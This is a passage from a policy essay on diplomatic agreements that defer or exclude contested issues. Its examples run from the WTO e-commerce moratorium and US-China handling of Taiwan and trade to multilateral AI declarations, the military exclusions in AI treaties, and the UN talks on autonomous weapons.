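WTO members have also used expiry dates in electronic commerce. In 1998 they agreed to a temporary ban, or moratorium, on customs duties on electronic transmissions such as downloaded software and films, and they usually renewed it at their ministerial conferences. In 2024 they extended it until the next conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first, according to International Trade Today's *WTO Members Extend E-Commerce Moratorium at MC13* (2024). They also promised periodic reviews of their work on electronic commerce.

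India and South Africa, among others, wanted to keep the option of charging duties. They argued that governments would lose revenue as films and books that once crossed borders as taxable goods became downloads. These countries had the advantage because the ban would end if members did nothing, so exporters of digital products had to win everyone's agreement again every two years or so. The exporters managed this for 28 years, but the renewals did not settle whether the ban should be permanent or even exactly what it covered.

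In Yaoundé, the United States asked for the ban on e-commerce tariffs to be made permanent. Its ambassador to the WTO, Joseph Barloon, told Reuters that this would give Washington confidence to remain "fully engaged" in the organisation. Diplomats said the Americans might accept a ten-year extension and others were exploring five to ten years, but one doubted that all members would agree to more than two. A late draft offered support for developing countries and a review clause. Bloomberg Government's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026) reports that members could not agree on the length of an extension. The ban expired on 30 March, for the first time.

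If another two-year renewal was available, the United States and its allies lost the ban on duties by holding out for more. They may have judged that another short renewal was worth little. One senior diplomat also expected the United States to use a lapse as an excuse to attack the WTO, so Washington may have seen some advantage in failure. The immediate damage is limited, because governments can now charge duties but don't have to, and they would first need a practical way to tax a download.

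After the conference failed to renew the ban, 66 countries went ahead with a separate agreement to keep duties at zero, according to CAMEPI's *MC14 progress stalls but 66 countries press on with e-commerce moratorium* (2026). This gets around the consensus rule but does not bind the countries most likely to introduce duties. In July the United States and Brazil joined India and Pakistan in questioning the deal's status at the WTO, while Singapore and China defended the interim arrangements, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026).

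The General Council met on 5 and 6 October 2026. The United States criticised the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, for accepting the formal deposit of the agreement, and the EU defended her right to do so, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026). The meeting ended without a decision on the original, lapsed ban, as Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports. Members who want to restore the ban now need the agreement of every country that has just regained the right to charge duties, and may have to offer more than they would have in March.

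## How the United States and China have set disputes aside before

American and Chinese leaders have been setting disputes aside since 1972, mostly without the deadlines and expiry dates that WTO members use. They built a huge trading relationship without agreeing about Taiwan. But the Taiwan dispute has repeatedly interrupted their talks on other subjects, including some that the United States had tried hard to keep separate.

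### The Chinese formula

Chinese officials call this tactic *qiu tong cun yi*, or "seeking common ground while reserving differences". They trace it to Zhou Enlai, China's premier, who used it in April 1955 at a conference of Asian and African governments in Bandung, Indonesia, where several delegations were strongly anti-communist. In his *Supplementary Speech of Premier Zhou Enlai at the Plenary Session* (1955), Zhou said he could have asked the conference to discuss Taiwan or China's seat at the United Nations, but had chosen not to because the delegates would then be "dragged into disputes about all these problems without any solution".

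In the same speech, Zhou still called Taiwan Chinese territory and its "liberation" an internal affair. He wanted the delegates to agree on opposing colonialism, and told them that nobody had to give up any other view to do so.

The formula is still in official use. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Partners May Have Differences, But They Seek Common Ground* (2022) translates the second half as "shelving differences", which suggests that China will leave a dispute alone. "Reserving" is closer to the Chinese, since *cun* means to keep or store. The ministry published the article three weeks after it cut off eight kinds of cooperation with the United States over Taiwan. The formula is consistent with that decision if reserving a difference includes keeping the right to raise it again.

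### Taiwan in three communiqués

After losing China's civil war in 1949, the Nationalist government retreated to Taiwan. The United States continued to recognise it as the government of all China and promised by treaty to defend it. In April 1971 Beijing told Washington that relations could be fundamentally restored only if American forces left Taiwan, according to *Nixon's China's Visit and "Sino-U.S. Joint Communiqué"*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

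Nixon went to China the following February without having met that condition. The Nixon Foundation (2013) recounts that the Americans had drafted a joint statement that smoothed over the two sides' differences, but Zhou rejected it and insisted on stating them. The *Shanghai Communiqué of 28 February 1972* therefore gives each government's view of Taiwan in a separate paragraph. China calls Beijing the sole legal government of China and demands that all American forces leave the island. The United States "acknowledges" that Chinese people on both sides of the Taiwan Strait believe there is one China that includes Taiwan, and does not challenge this.

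The United States could acknowledge this belief without sharing it. The wording also left open who should govern this one China, as PBS points out. The governments in Beijing and Taipei each claimed to govern it, so either could have accepted the sentence. The Americans called the withdrawal of their forces an "ultimate objective" but gave no date, promising only to reduce them as tension in the area diminished.

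The two countries then established full diplomatic relations on 1 January 1979. The United States agreed to recognise Beijing, end its defence treaty with Taiwan and withdraw its remaining troops from the island, but it still intended to sell Taiwan weapons after a one-year pause. During talks in Beijing in 1978, American officials had been impressed by China's "tacit acceptance" of such sales, according to the Office of the Historian at the US State Department.

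The Americans had misread the Chinese position. On 15 December 1978, hours before the public announcement, the chief American diplomat in Beijing, Leonard Woodcock, told Deng Xiaoping that arms sales to Taiwan would continue. Deng "exploded with fury", in the words of China-US Focus. According to Woodcock's cable, *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Liaison Office in China*, Deng said he could not agree, and that the sales would preserve the essence of the defence treaty and block a peaceful settlement with Taiwan. But he then suggested that if President Carter avoided direct answers about arms sales, the two governments could discuss them "at a later stage".

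Woodcock told Deng that the public mood in America would change and make the question of arms sales to Taiwan easier to handle. His prediction failed within four months. In March 1979 Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which commits the United States to supplying Taiwan with the arms it needs to defend itself. After that, no president could end the sales for good unless Congress changed the law.

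China soon raised arms sales again and threatened to downgrade relations. This led to a third communiqué in August 1982, which the American Institute in Taiwan, the unofficial US embassy, reproduces in *U.S.-PRC Joint Communique (1982)*. In it, the two governments acknowledged that their earlier talks had not settled the question. The United States said its sales would not exceed the level of recent years in quantity or quality, and that it intended to reduce them gradually until there was a "final resolution", but it again gave no date.

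President Reagan wrote in an internal memo the same day that any reduction in arms sales depended absolutely on China's commitment to a peaceful solution, and that the United States would maintain Taiwan's ability to defend itself relative to China's military strength. A month earlier, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020), an American envoy had privately given Taiwan's president a set of assurances. According to the American Institute in Taiwan, these included that Washington had not agreed to a date for ending arms sales or to consult Beijing about them.

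The United States could honour both the communiqué and the memo only while China's forces stayed about the same. If China doubled the number of missiles aimed at Taiwan, the communiqué would still call for the United States to sell fewer weapons, while Reagan's memo would call for it to sell more. China's forces did grow, and in 1992 President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters. China responded by leaving talks among the major powers on limiting arms sales to the Middle East.

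The sales have since become much larger. The United States cleared an $11 billion package in December 2025. Congress approved a $14 billion package the following month, but it still needs Trump's approval, and he has called it a possible "negotiating chip" with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026).

### Whether postponing Taiwan was worth it

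Setting Taiwan aside allowed the two countries to cooperate on intelligence and trade. In the 1980s they ran listening posts in western China that tracked Soviet missile tests. Their trade in goods grew from about $2 billion in 1979 to a record $690 billion in 2022. They have also avoided war over Taiwan, though probably more because of deterrence than because of any communiqué.

The dispute over Taiwan is harder to settle than it was in 1978. American law now requires support for Taiwan's defence, and China has built forces that could threaten an invasion. Taiwan has also become a democracy. Unlike in 1978, any settlement would have to satisfy its voters, most of whom don't want to be governed from Beijing.

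Postponement can't be blamed for all of this, since Taiwan's voters and China's economic growth would have mattered anyway. A full settlement also doesn't seem to have been possible. Woodcock told Deng that no American administration could deny arms to Taiwan, and Deng said he could never agree to the sales. If the two governments had insisted on settling the question first, they would probably have had no diplomatic relations, and the sales would have continued anyway. Postponing the question was better for both of them than that outcome.

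The 1982 communiqué is easier to criticise than the Antarctic Treaty, which prevents every claimant from using the delay to strengthen its position. Under the communiqué, the United States was to limit its arms sales, but China did not have to limit its forces, and each government attached its own conditions to the bargain. The communiqué gave each a reason to accuse the other of breaking a promise, and both still do.

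### Phase One without a phase two

Trump and China's vice premier, Liu He, signed the "Phase One" trade deal in January 2020, after 18 months of rising tariffs. China promised to protect intellectual property, remove some barriers to American farm products, open its financial sector and buy far more American goods and services. The two governments postponed two of the main American complaints, industrial subsidies and state-owned firms, to a second phase.

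China promised to buy at least $502.4 billion of American exports over two years, $200 billion more than it would have bought at 2017 levels. In *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports*, the trade economist Chad Bown (2022) calculated that it bought $288.8 billion, $13.6 billion less than if purchases had stayed at the 2017 level.

| Exports | Share of the 2020–21 commitment that China bought |
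|---|---|
| Farm products | 83% |
| Manufactured goods | 59% |
| Services | 52% |
| Energy | 37% |
| All | 57% |

The targets were unrealistic from the start. American energy companies had warned the administration in January 2020 that they lacked the capacity to meet theirs. Aircraft sales reached 18 percent of their target, largely because two crashes had grounded Boeing's 737 MAX. Bown found that China was never on pace to meet the commitments, even in the first six months. The pandemic also wrecked tourism and business travel, which had made up more than half of American services exports to China.

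The second phase never began. In July 2020 Trump said he was no longer thinking about it because the pandemic had damaged relations too badly. In 2021, Biden administration officials said they would not seek phase two talks because they did not expect China to change its economic system. Bown concluded that the trade war and the deal had done little to change how China ran its economy, which was becoming more state-centred.

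This result is discouraging for the idea of holding something back for a later negotiation. The United States kept most of its tariffs, and Trump said when he signed the phase one deal that he would remove them if the two countries completed phase two. This is roughly what Acharya and Ortner's bargainers do when they leave part of the easy issue unsettled, but in their model both sides gain from the later trade. Subsidies and state firms are central to how the Communist Party runs the economy, so lower tariffs may never have been enough to persuade Beijing to change them. The tariffs also became harder for Washington to give up because some American manufacturers and unions came to rely on them. Biden kept most of them and raised several in 2024.

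Phase One kept tariffs from escalating for about five years. In 2025 the two governments started a much bigger trade war, each imposing tariffs above 100 percent, and China restricted exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. At the end of October they agreed on a one-year truce, which took effect in November. In September 2026 they extended it by only two months, leaving tariffs, purchases, rare earths and technology restrictions for the next round, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). Bessent said China was buying the soybeans it had promised but was behind on a pledge to buy $17 billion of other farm goods.

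### The 2015 cyber agreement

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". They left out spying for national security, which both countries do. That was a large omission, because hackers whom American officials linked to China had recently stolen the personnel records of more than 20 million people from the US government.

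Because of the exclusion, whether a theft broke the agreement depended on its purpose. A hacker who copies a jet engine's design might be helping the Chinese air force, which the agreement allows, or a maker of passenger aircraft, which it prohibits. One state-owned company may supply both. Investigators can often trace a theft, but they can rarely show what the hacker's government meant to do with the design. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, says the agreement was short-lived and unenforceable because neither government trusted the other to judge intent.

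There is some evidence that commercial hacking fell for a time. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that break-ins by groups based in China had dropped by about 90 percent in two years. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. In May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and in 2015 it was preparing sanctions. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which may have stopped officers from hacking for private profit. Some of the remaining hackers may have become harder to detect.

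The restraint did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. By then the trade war had started, so China had less reason to protect the relationship. The agreement may have helped extend a decline that American pressure had started, but the timing makes it hard to credit the agreement with much more.

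### The channels China closed in 2022

John Kerry, Biden's climate envoy, wanted to treat climate change as a "critical standalone issue", separate from disputes over trade and human rights (Axios, 2021). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, rejected this in September 2021, telling Kerry that an oasis surrounded by deserts would sooner or later become desert too (China Daily, 2021). Washington therefore had almost a year's warning that China did not regard the climate talks as separate.

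In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Within days, China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on climate change, illegal drugs, cross-border crime, criminal cases and the return of illegal migrants (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, 2022). The announced measures did not include trade or finance.

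Beijing appears to have chosen deliberately which talks to suspend. American officials had asked for Chinese help on climate and on the chemicals that drug gangs use to make fentanyl, so suspending those talks hurt Washington more than Beijing. When one government wants talks much more than the other does, the other can suspend them to apply pressure.

Some channels stayed closed for a long time.

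| Channel closed in August 2022 | When it restarted |
|---|---|
| Climate talks | Agreed in November 2022, with Kerry in Beijing in July 2023 |
| Defence policy talks | January 2024 |
| Counternarcotics | January 2024 |
| Talks on military safety at sea | April 2024 |
| Calls between regional commanders | September 2024 |

The military channels, which might help prevent an accident near Taiwan, were among the slowest to resume. China had cut them while its forces were holding large exercises around the island, when an accident was unusually likely.

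A crisis line that China had not formally suspended also failed. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to call his Chinese counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, which the two countries had set up for such emergencies. As Kimmel recounts, the Chinese military did not connect the call. China's defence ministry later said that shooting down the balloon had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The equipment was working, but answering would have looked like a concession. Kimmel worries that a hotline for AI incidents could go unused in the same way.

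### When talks have survived a dispute

Talks have survived best when China wanted something it could get only by continuing them. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war with Yugoslavia, killing three people. China suspended military contacts and talks on human rights and arms control. It also broke off negotiations with the United States over joining the WTO, but resumed them in September and completed a deal in November. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, the Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days. China still joined the WTO that December.

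Trade had other advantages, including support from large companies in both countries, so these cases don't prove that China's interest in membership was decisive. But China's interests would also explain its choices in 2022, when it left trade and finance alone while ending talks that mattered more to the United States.

The events of 2026 suggest that countries can also keep talks going by not provoking each other over the dispute they have set aside. The week before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Beijing is believed to have warned that it would call off the summit if Trump approved the $14 billion arms package for Taiwan, according to *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026). Trump did not approve it. The summit went ahead and launched the AI dialogue but left Taiwan and technology competition unresolved, as ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) describes.

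Taiwan's representative in Washington, Alexander Yui, noted that neither government had mentioned Taiwan in its list of results, according to IANS's *Taiwan presses Trump on $14 billion arms deal* (2026). But Xi had privately pressed Trump to oppose Taiwanese independence, according to Chinese state media cited in the Associated Press' *Trump asked Xi if China wanted to buy US arms* (2026). At a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi proposed working together on AI and also warned of "great turbulence" if the United States mishandled Taiwan.

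Trump may have had other reasons for delaying the sale, such as the trade truce. If the delay helped save the summit, Taiwan has borne part of the burden of keeping the dispute over it off the agenda. It has already paid for the weapons, and in mid-November it was still waiting for them.

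## What multilateral AI agreements have left out

Dozens of governments have signed joint statements and agreements on AI since 2023. They have seldom agreed on why AI needs governing, and they have nearly always left out its military uses. Legal scholars have a theory of when it is sensible to reach an agreement without agreeing on the reasons for it. Military uses were left out because some governments would not have signed otherwise.

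### Agreeing on a measure without agreeing why

Judges often agree on who should win a case while disagreeing about the principles behind the decision. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that such agreement is an important source of social stability. When people disagree about an abstraction, they can look for agreement on something more specific. One judge might want a factory to stop polluting a river because people downstream have a right to clean water, and another because the damage costs more than the factory earns. They can order it to stop without agreeing on the reason.

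Sunstein's judges decide the issue in front of them and set aside only the justification, whereas the negotiators who left out chemical weapons or farm subsidies set aside a decision that somebody wanted. Constitution-makers can do the reverse. Sunstein (2007) points out in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* that they agree on phrases such as "freedom of speech" while disagreeing about what those phrases require. This is closer to deliberate ambiguity, because someone still has to make the decisions later.

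Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed using Sunstein's idea in AI policy, where experts were split. Some worried mainly about harms that AI was already causing, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and others about advanced systems that might one day threaten human survival. Both groups might support rules on publishing AI research that people could misuse, for example, the first out of concern about criminals and disinformation and the second out of concern about the open development of much more powerful systems. Stix and Maas thought the experts would have more influence on policymakers if they made joint proposals.

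Stix and Maas set two conditions. The parties must be unlikely to resolve their underlying disagreement soon, and they must urgently need to deal with a practical problem they share. Stix and Maas acknowledge that others may dispute whether AI meets either condition.

They also admit that such an agreement may be brittle. Because the parties have not examined their reasons, they may not know how far they agree. Suppose both groups support safety tests for AI models. Someone worried about biased hiring software may be content with a test before the product goes on sale, while someone worried about a model escaping human control will want tests during training, possibly months before release. The groups will discover this difference only when someone has to schedule the tests.

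A quick agreement may also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. For diplomacy, the most important weakness is vagueness. If the parties agree only that developers should be "responsible", they have stopped arguing about principles but still have no policy. Stix and Maas call this a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario" and recommend staying close to concrete measures.

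### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The international AI summits are a reasonable test of this proposal, although governments have interests that experts do not. Both sets of worries have competed for space on the agenda since the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that mentioned bias and privacy but concentrated on frontier AI. It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, but committed the signatories to little beyond studying the risks and continuing to talk.

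Governments were more specific in Seoul in May 2024. A statement by ministers named severe risks, including models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons or that could evade human oversight. The ministers also promised to work on thresholds beyond which a model would be too dangerous without further safeguards. China took part but did not sign the statement. Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, went further and promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

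France renamed the next meeting the AI Action Summit and widened its agenda to jobs, energy use and access to AI in poorer countries. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe the mixed reactions. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had led a large international report on AI safety, but the organisers did not invite him to present it in the official programme. Companies had no clear opportunity to report on their Seoul promises. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, urged governments not to sign the declaration. People who had always thought those dangers exaggerated were pleased that the summit finally discussed bias and how poorly AI often works outside the English-speaking world.

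China signed in Paris, but the United States and Britain did not. Britain cited national security and "global governance". By most accounts, the American refusal reflected the Trump administration's dislike of regulation. A year later in New Delhi, all three countries endorsed a declaration. Fortune (2026) described the text as nonbinding and the week as "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists seven themes in the declaration, including economic growth, science, wider access to AI, and secure and trusted systems.

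| Summit | Who signed | What the text said about severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | The most capable models could cause catastrophic harm |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU, including the US but not China | Named particular dangers and promised work on thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | 62 countries, the EU and the African Union, including China but not the US or UK | A general aim of safe, secure and trustworthy AI |
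| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations, including the US, China and the UK | Secure and trusted AI as one of seven themes |

The number of signatories roughly tripled, and the range of subjects grew. For a country with few data centres and no AI companies, the later summits were probably more useful than the earlier ones. But the commitments on severe risks became weaker after Seoul, so the summits have mostly addressed the two sets of concerns at different times. Stix and Maas had hoped for measures that people with either set of concerns would support at the same time.

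Governments hardly tried Sunstein's method, so it would be unfair to blame the method for this. The Bletchley declaration was an agreement on an abstraction and included almost no measures. The change of government in Washington in January 2025 would also have weakened any later text on severe risks, however firmly the reasons had been set out in earlier ones. Still, the Bletchley signatories had promised to meet again but not to discuss the same dangers, which left later hosts free to change the subject.

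European law is a more encouraging example. The EU's AI Act of 2024 restricts biased and intrusive uses of AI and also regulates the most powerful general-purpose models, so both groups got something they wanted. A voluntary code published in 2025 helps companies comply with the rules on models. Its safety chapter directs developers of the most powerful models to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. A company can follow those instructions without agreeing with the reasons for them. Bruun and colleagues report that most large Western developers had signed the code by January 2026. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accepted only the safety chapter, Meta refused the whole code, and no Chinese company had signed. Unlike any of the summit declarations, the code has the advantage of being backed by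 a law.

### How three agreements exclude the armed forces

The Council of Europe (2024) convention on AI and human rights, opened for signature in Vilnius, states: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." Governments also "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, though these activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions.

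A third clause exempts research on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. For frontier AI, this exemption may matter as much as the military exclusion, since a developer could do much of its most dangerous work before releasing anything.

Excluding defence probably did little to secure agreement. In an explanatory report, the Council of Europe says the drafters took the wording from the organisation's founding statute, which has kept defence out of its work since 1949. The drafters had more choice over the security clause. Eleven non-European states took part in the negotiations, including the United States and Israel, and a treaty that covered their intelligence agencies would have been much harder for them to sign. But the clause left a large loophole because, as SecurityWeek points out, governments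 can describe almost anything as national security when tensions are high. Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, called the convention's principles "overbroad and fraught with caveats".

The EU AI Act's exclusion for military AI grew during the negotiations. The European Commission's original proposal excluded AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", according to ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022). The final Act excludes systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers private contractors as well as armies. Negotiators settled this wording only in the last stage of the talks, according to Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law.

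The Act's preamble justifies the exclusion partly by citing the EU's founding treaty, which leaves national security as each member's own responsibility (*Recital 24*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). Governments guard that responsibility closely, so the Act may well not have passed without the exclusion. The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion, so a company that sells the same model to the public and to an army still has to meet the Act's requirements for the model, although they don't apply to the army's own use of it.

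At the United Nations, governments broadened the exclusion of military AI over successive drafts of a resolution setting up a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A June 2025 draft mentioned only that the digital agreement behind the two bodies dealt with "the non-military domain", according to UN General Assembly records. In the next version, they added that the new resolution "does not touch" military AI either. By mid-July, they had extended the exclusion to everything the panel and the dialogue might do.

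The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) kept that version, stating that both bodies' activities "are limited to the non-military domain". The panel's 40 experts therefore cannot assess AI in weapons, even if they come to think it the most urgent danger. The resolution says that at a review in the assembly's session starting in September 2027, the assembly "may" consider whether to continue the two bodies' terms. It doesn't have to reopen the military question then, so the resolution excludes military AI rather than deferring it.

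The assembly adopted the resolution without a vote in August 2025. In December, Russia and the United States both voted against two resolutions on military AI, so leaving the military out plausibly avoided a Russian objection to the panel and the dialogue. The United States still stayed away from the launch of the dialogue in September 2025, and later objected to the panel too. The Inquirer reports that an American delegate said "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. She objected to who would have authority, which the narrower scope did not address.

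Conversely, the UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". Two groups of diplomats can therefore discuss the same general-purpose model, with one group limited to its civilian uses and the other to its military uses.

### Summits on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started REAIM, a separate series of summits on responsible military AI, in The Hague in 2023. The United States and China both endorsed the first summit's call to action. China declined to endorse the text from the 2024 summit in Seoul, and neither China nor the United States signed the one agreed in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Their refusal probably made other governments more hesitant, according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*.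 The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma". Each might accept limits if its rivals did, but none wants to restrain its own forces and then fight an enemy that has not.

An expert commission had advised the A Coruña summit that no AI system should ever be able to authorise a nuclear strike, and recommended a permanent international dialogue. The American government, however, promised dominance in autonomous weapons in its 2025 national security strategy, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Washington has also suspended its own earlier effort to gather support for a declaration on responsible military AI. Outside these forums, the main common ground among the big powers is a 2024 US–China statement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

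The UN held its first informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026. Most governments there wanted a permanent UN process, and China supported one. The United States did not attend. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, Russia said it would accept a dialogue in which every participant had a veto, and suggested holding it in the UN Disarmament Commission. The commission was an awkward choice because American objections had just prevented it from meeting formally.

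Having several forums has also given governments a reason to wait. Many wanted to know the outcome of the talks on autonomous weapons before committing to anything broader. But the UN's disarmament committee met in October 2026, a month before the conference on autonomous weapons. Kenya will host the next REAIM summit in April 2027.

### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon can find, choose and attack a target without further human involvement. In November 2013, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers, agreed to discuss these weapons. The members decide by consensus, and a group of government experts has led the discussions since 2017.

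By 2019 the experts agreed that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans must remain responsible for using them, but they could not agree on whether new rules were necessary. Campaigners hoped the convention's 2021 review conference would decide to negotiate a treaty, but governments agreed "merely to continue discussions", according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021). For 2024 to 2026, governments told the experts to draft elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature", which set aside the question of whether it would be legally binding.

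This let the experts make some progress on the substance. Support grew for banning autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and limiting the rest. But governments that wanted weak rules could also pursue them through definitions. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted that the text cover only "lethal" systems, which most others feared would create a loophole for weapons that injure people or destroy property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to count a weapon as autonomous only if it identified, selected and engaged targets itself, while Britain and others thought identification was already part of selection. Bruun and colleagues see these technical arguments as a contest over which weapons a future agreement would leave out.

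The most promising compromise was the chair's proposed phrase, "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Most governments accepted it, although India and Israel had reservations. They agreed much less on why it was needed. Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross argued that the laws of war already require such control. The United States replied that control and judgment are useful ways to comply with the law but are not themselves legal requirements.

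This looks like the kind of agreement Sunstein described, in which people support the same measure for different reasons. Judges can leave their reasons unsettled because their order binds the factory either way, but here the disagreement leaves it unclear whether anyone is bound. If Austria is right, an army that gives up human control is already breaking the law. If the United States is right, that army may be free to do so until its country accepts a new treaty.

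By 2025, 42 members were ready to begin negotiating an agreement. The UN General Assembly supported their aim that December by 164 votes to 6. The United States voted against, though it had voted for a similar resolution a year earlier. In October 2026 Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, proposed 30 days of negotiations over two years, with a draft treaty by 2028. Seven countries had wanted a draft in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

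The review conference in November accepted neither plan in full. Governments agreed to start developing international rules and gave the experts two years to draft a text, but left open whether it would be binding. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. According to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), Russia blocked formal treaty negotiations. This still went further than the 2021 conference, because the experts now have rules to write.

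Armies did not wait for an agreement before using autonomous and AI-assisted weapons. Fortune (2021) noted reports of autonomous munitions in Azerbaijan's war with Armenia and of autonomous guns deployed by Israel. Russia and Ukraine have since both used AI-assisted drones for surveillance, targeting and attack, according to Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting*. Each year of use has given armed forces another reason to refuse a ban, as happened with multiple-warhead missiles in the 1970s.

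The civilian agreements did not cause this delay, because the weapons talks began a decade before the first of them. It is also hard to see what including military uses would have achieved. Linkage worked in farm trade because Japan wanted something else from the package. The United States and Russia have shown little sign of wanting a civilian AI agreement enough to accept limits on weapons in return.

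Supporters of a ban could also leave the talks and negotiate their own treaty outside the UN, as governments did for landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) after consensus talks disappointed them. During the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour of a binding agreement on autonomous weapons (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). A treaty among them might discourage some sales and embarrass some users, but it would not bind the armies with the most advanced systems.

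### Whether civilian rules can stand alone

Robert Trager and colleagues, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), proposed an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. To qualify, a country would have to enforce agreed standards on the AI developers in its territory. Members could refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries or to sell those countries specialised chips, which would give governments a commercial reason to join.

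The best argument for limiting a scheme like this to civilian AI is that governments might accept it. Inspections of a company's safety procedures expose trade secrets, but they are easier to accept than inspections of an army's, which may show an enemy how to defeat it. Civil aviation, one of the models for the proposal, has long worked this way. The Chicago Convention of 1944 excludes military, customs and police aircraft, and flying still became far safer.

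The objection is that AI models are much easier to move between civilian and military work than aircraft are. The same model can summarise medical records and intelligence reports, and an army can copy it in minutes. The drafters of the European agreements tried to deal with this by looking at how a system is used. The Council of Europe's explanatory report, for instance, keeps "dual use" systems within the convention to the extent that they are intended for purposes other than national security.

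That approach works for rules about products. If a law requires a company to test a chatbot before selling it, the public is safer even if an army has an untested version. It works much less well for limits on building powerful models. If a treaty prohibited training runs above a certain size unless inspectors approved them, a government could avoid inspection by moving a large run to its defence ministry. Its rivals couldn't tell what the ministry was training, so they would want to do the same. A model trained by the military would also be just as dangerous if it escaped human control.

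Governments that signed the Chicago Convention kept their military aircraft out of its rules, but they promised to regulate those aircraft with "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft. An AI agreement could similarly ask governments to apply the same containment tests to military models as to civilian ones, using their own inspectors. Other countries could not check the results, so this would do little to slow an AI race. It might still prevent some accidents, which governments have reason to avoid even without outside checks.

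## Keeping chips out of the US–China AI safety talks

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI, but they drifted into trade complaints. The two governments tried again in 2026. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before a November summit, and both leaders still spoke in favour of cooperating on AI. This is some evidence that chips and safety can be kept apart, although the safety talks had produced so little by then that Beijing would not have gained much by suspending them.

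### From Geneva to Washington

Biden and Xi had agreed to the Geneva talks when they met in California in November 2023, but their governments described the purpose differently. The White House said the talks would address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety. Brookings pointed out that China's official news agency reported only that the two countries would establish a dialogue on AI. A Chinese delegate could reasonably think that such a dialogue should cover the chips AI runs on.

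The delegations were also mismatched. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander say the talks turned to trade because of this mismatch. That is probably only part of the explanation, because Chinese engineers might have had the same instructions to complain about chips.

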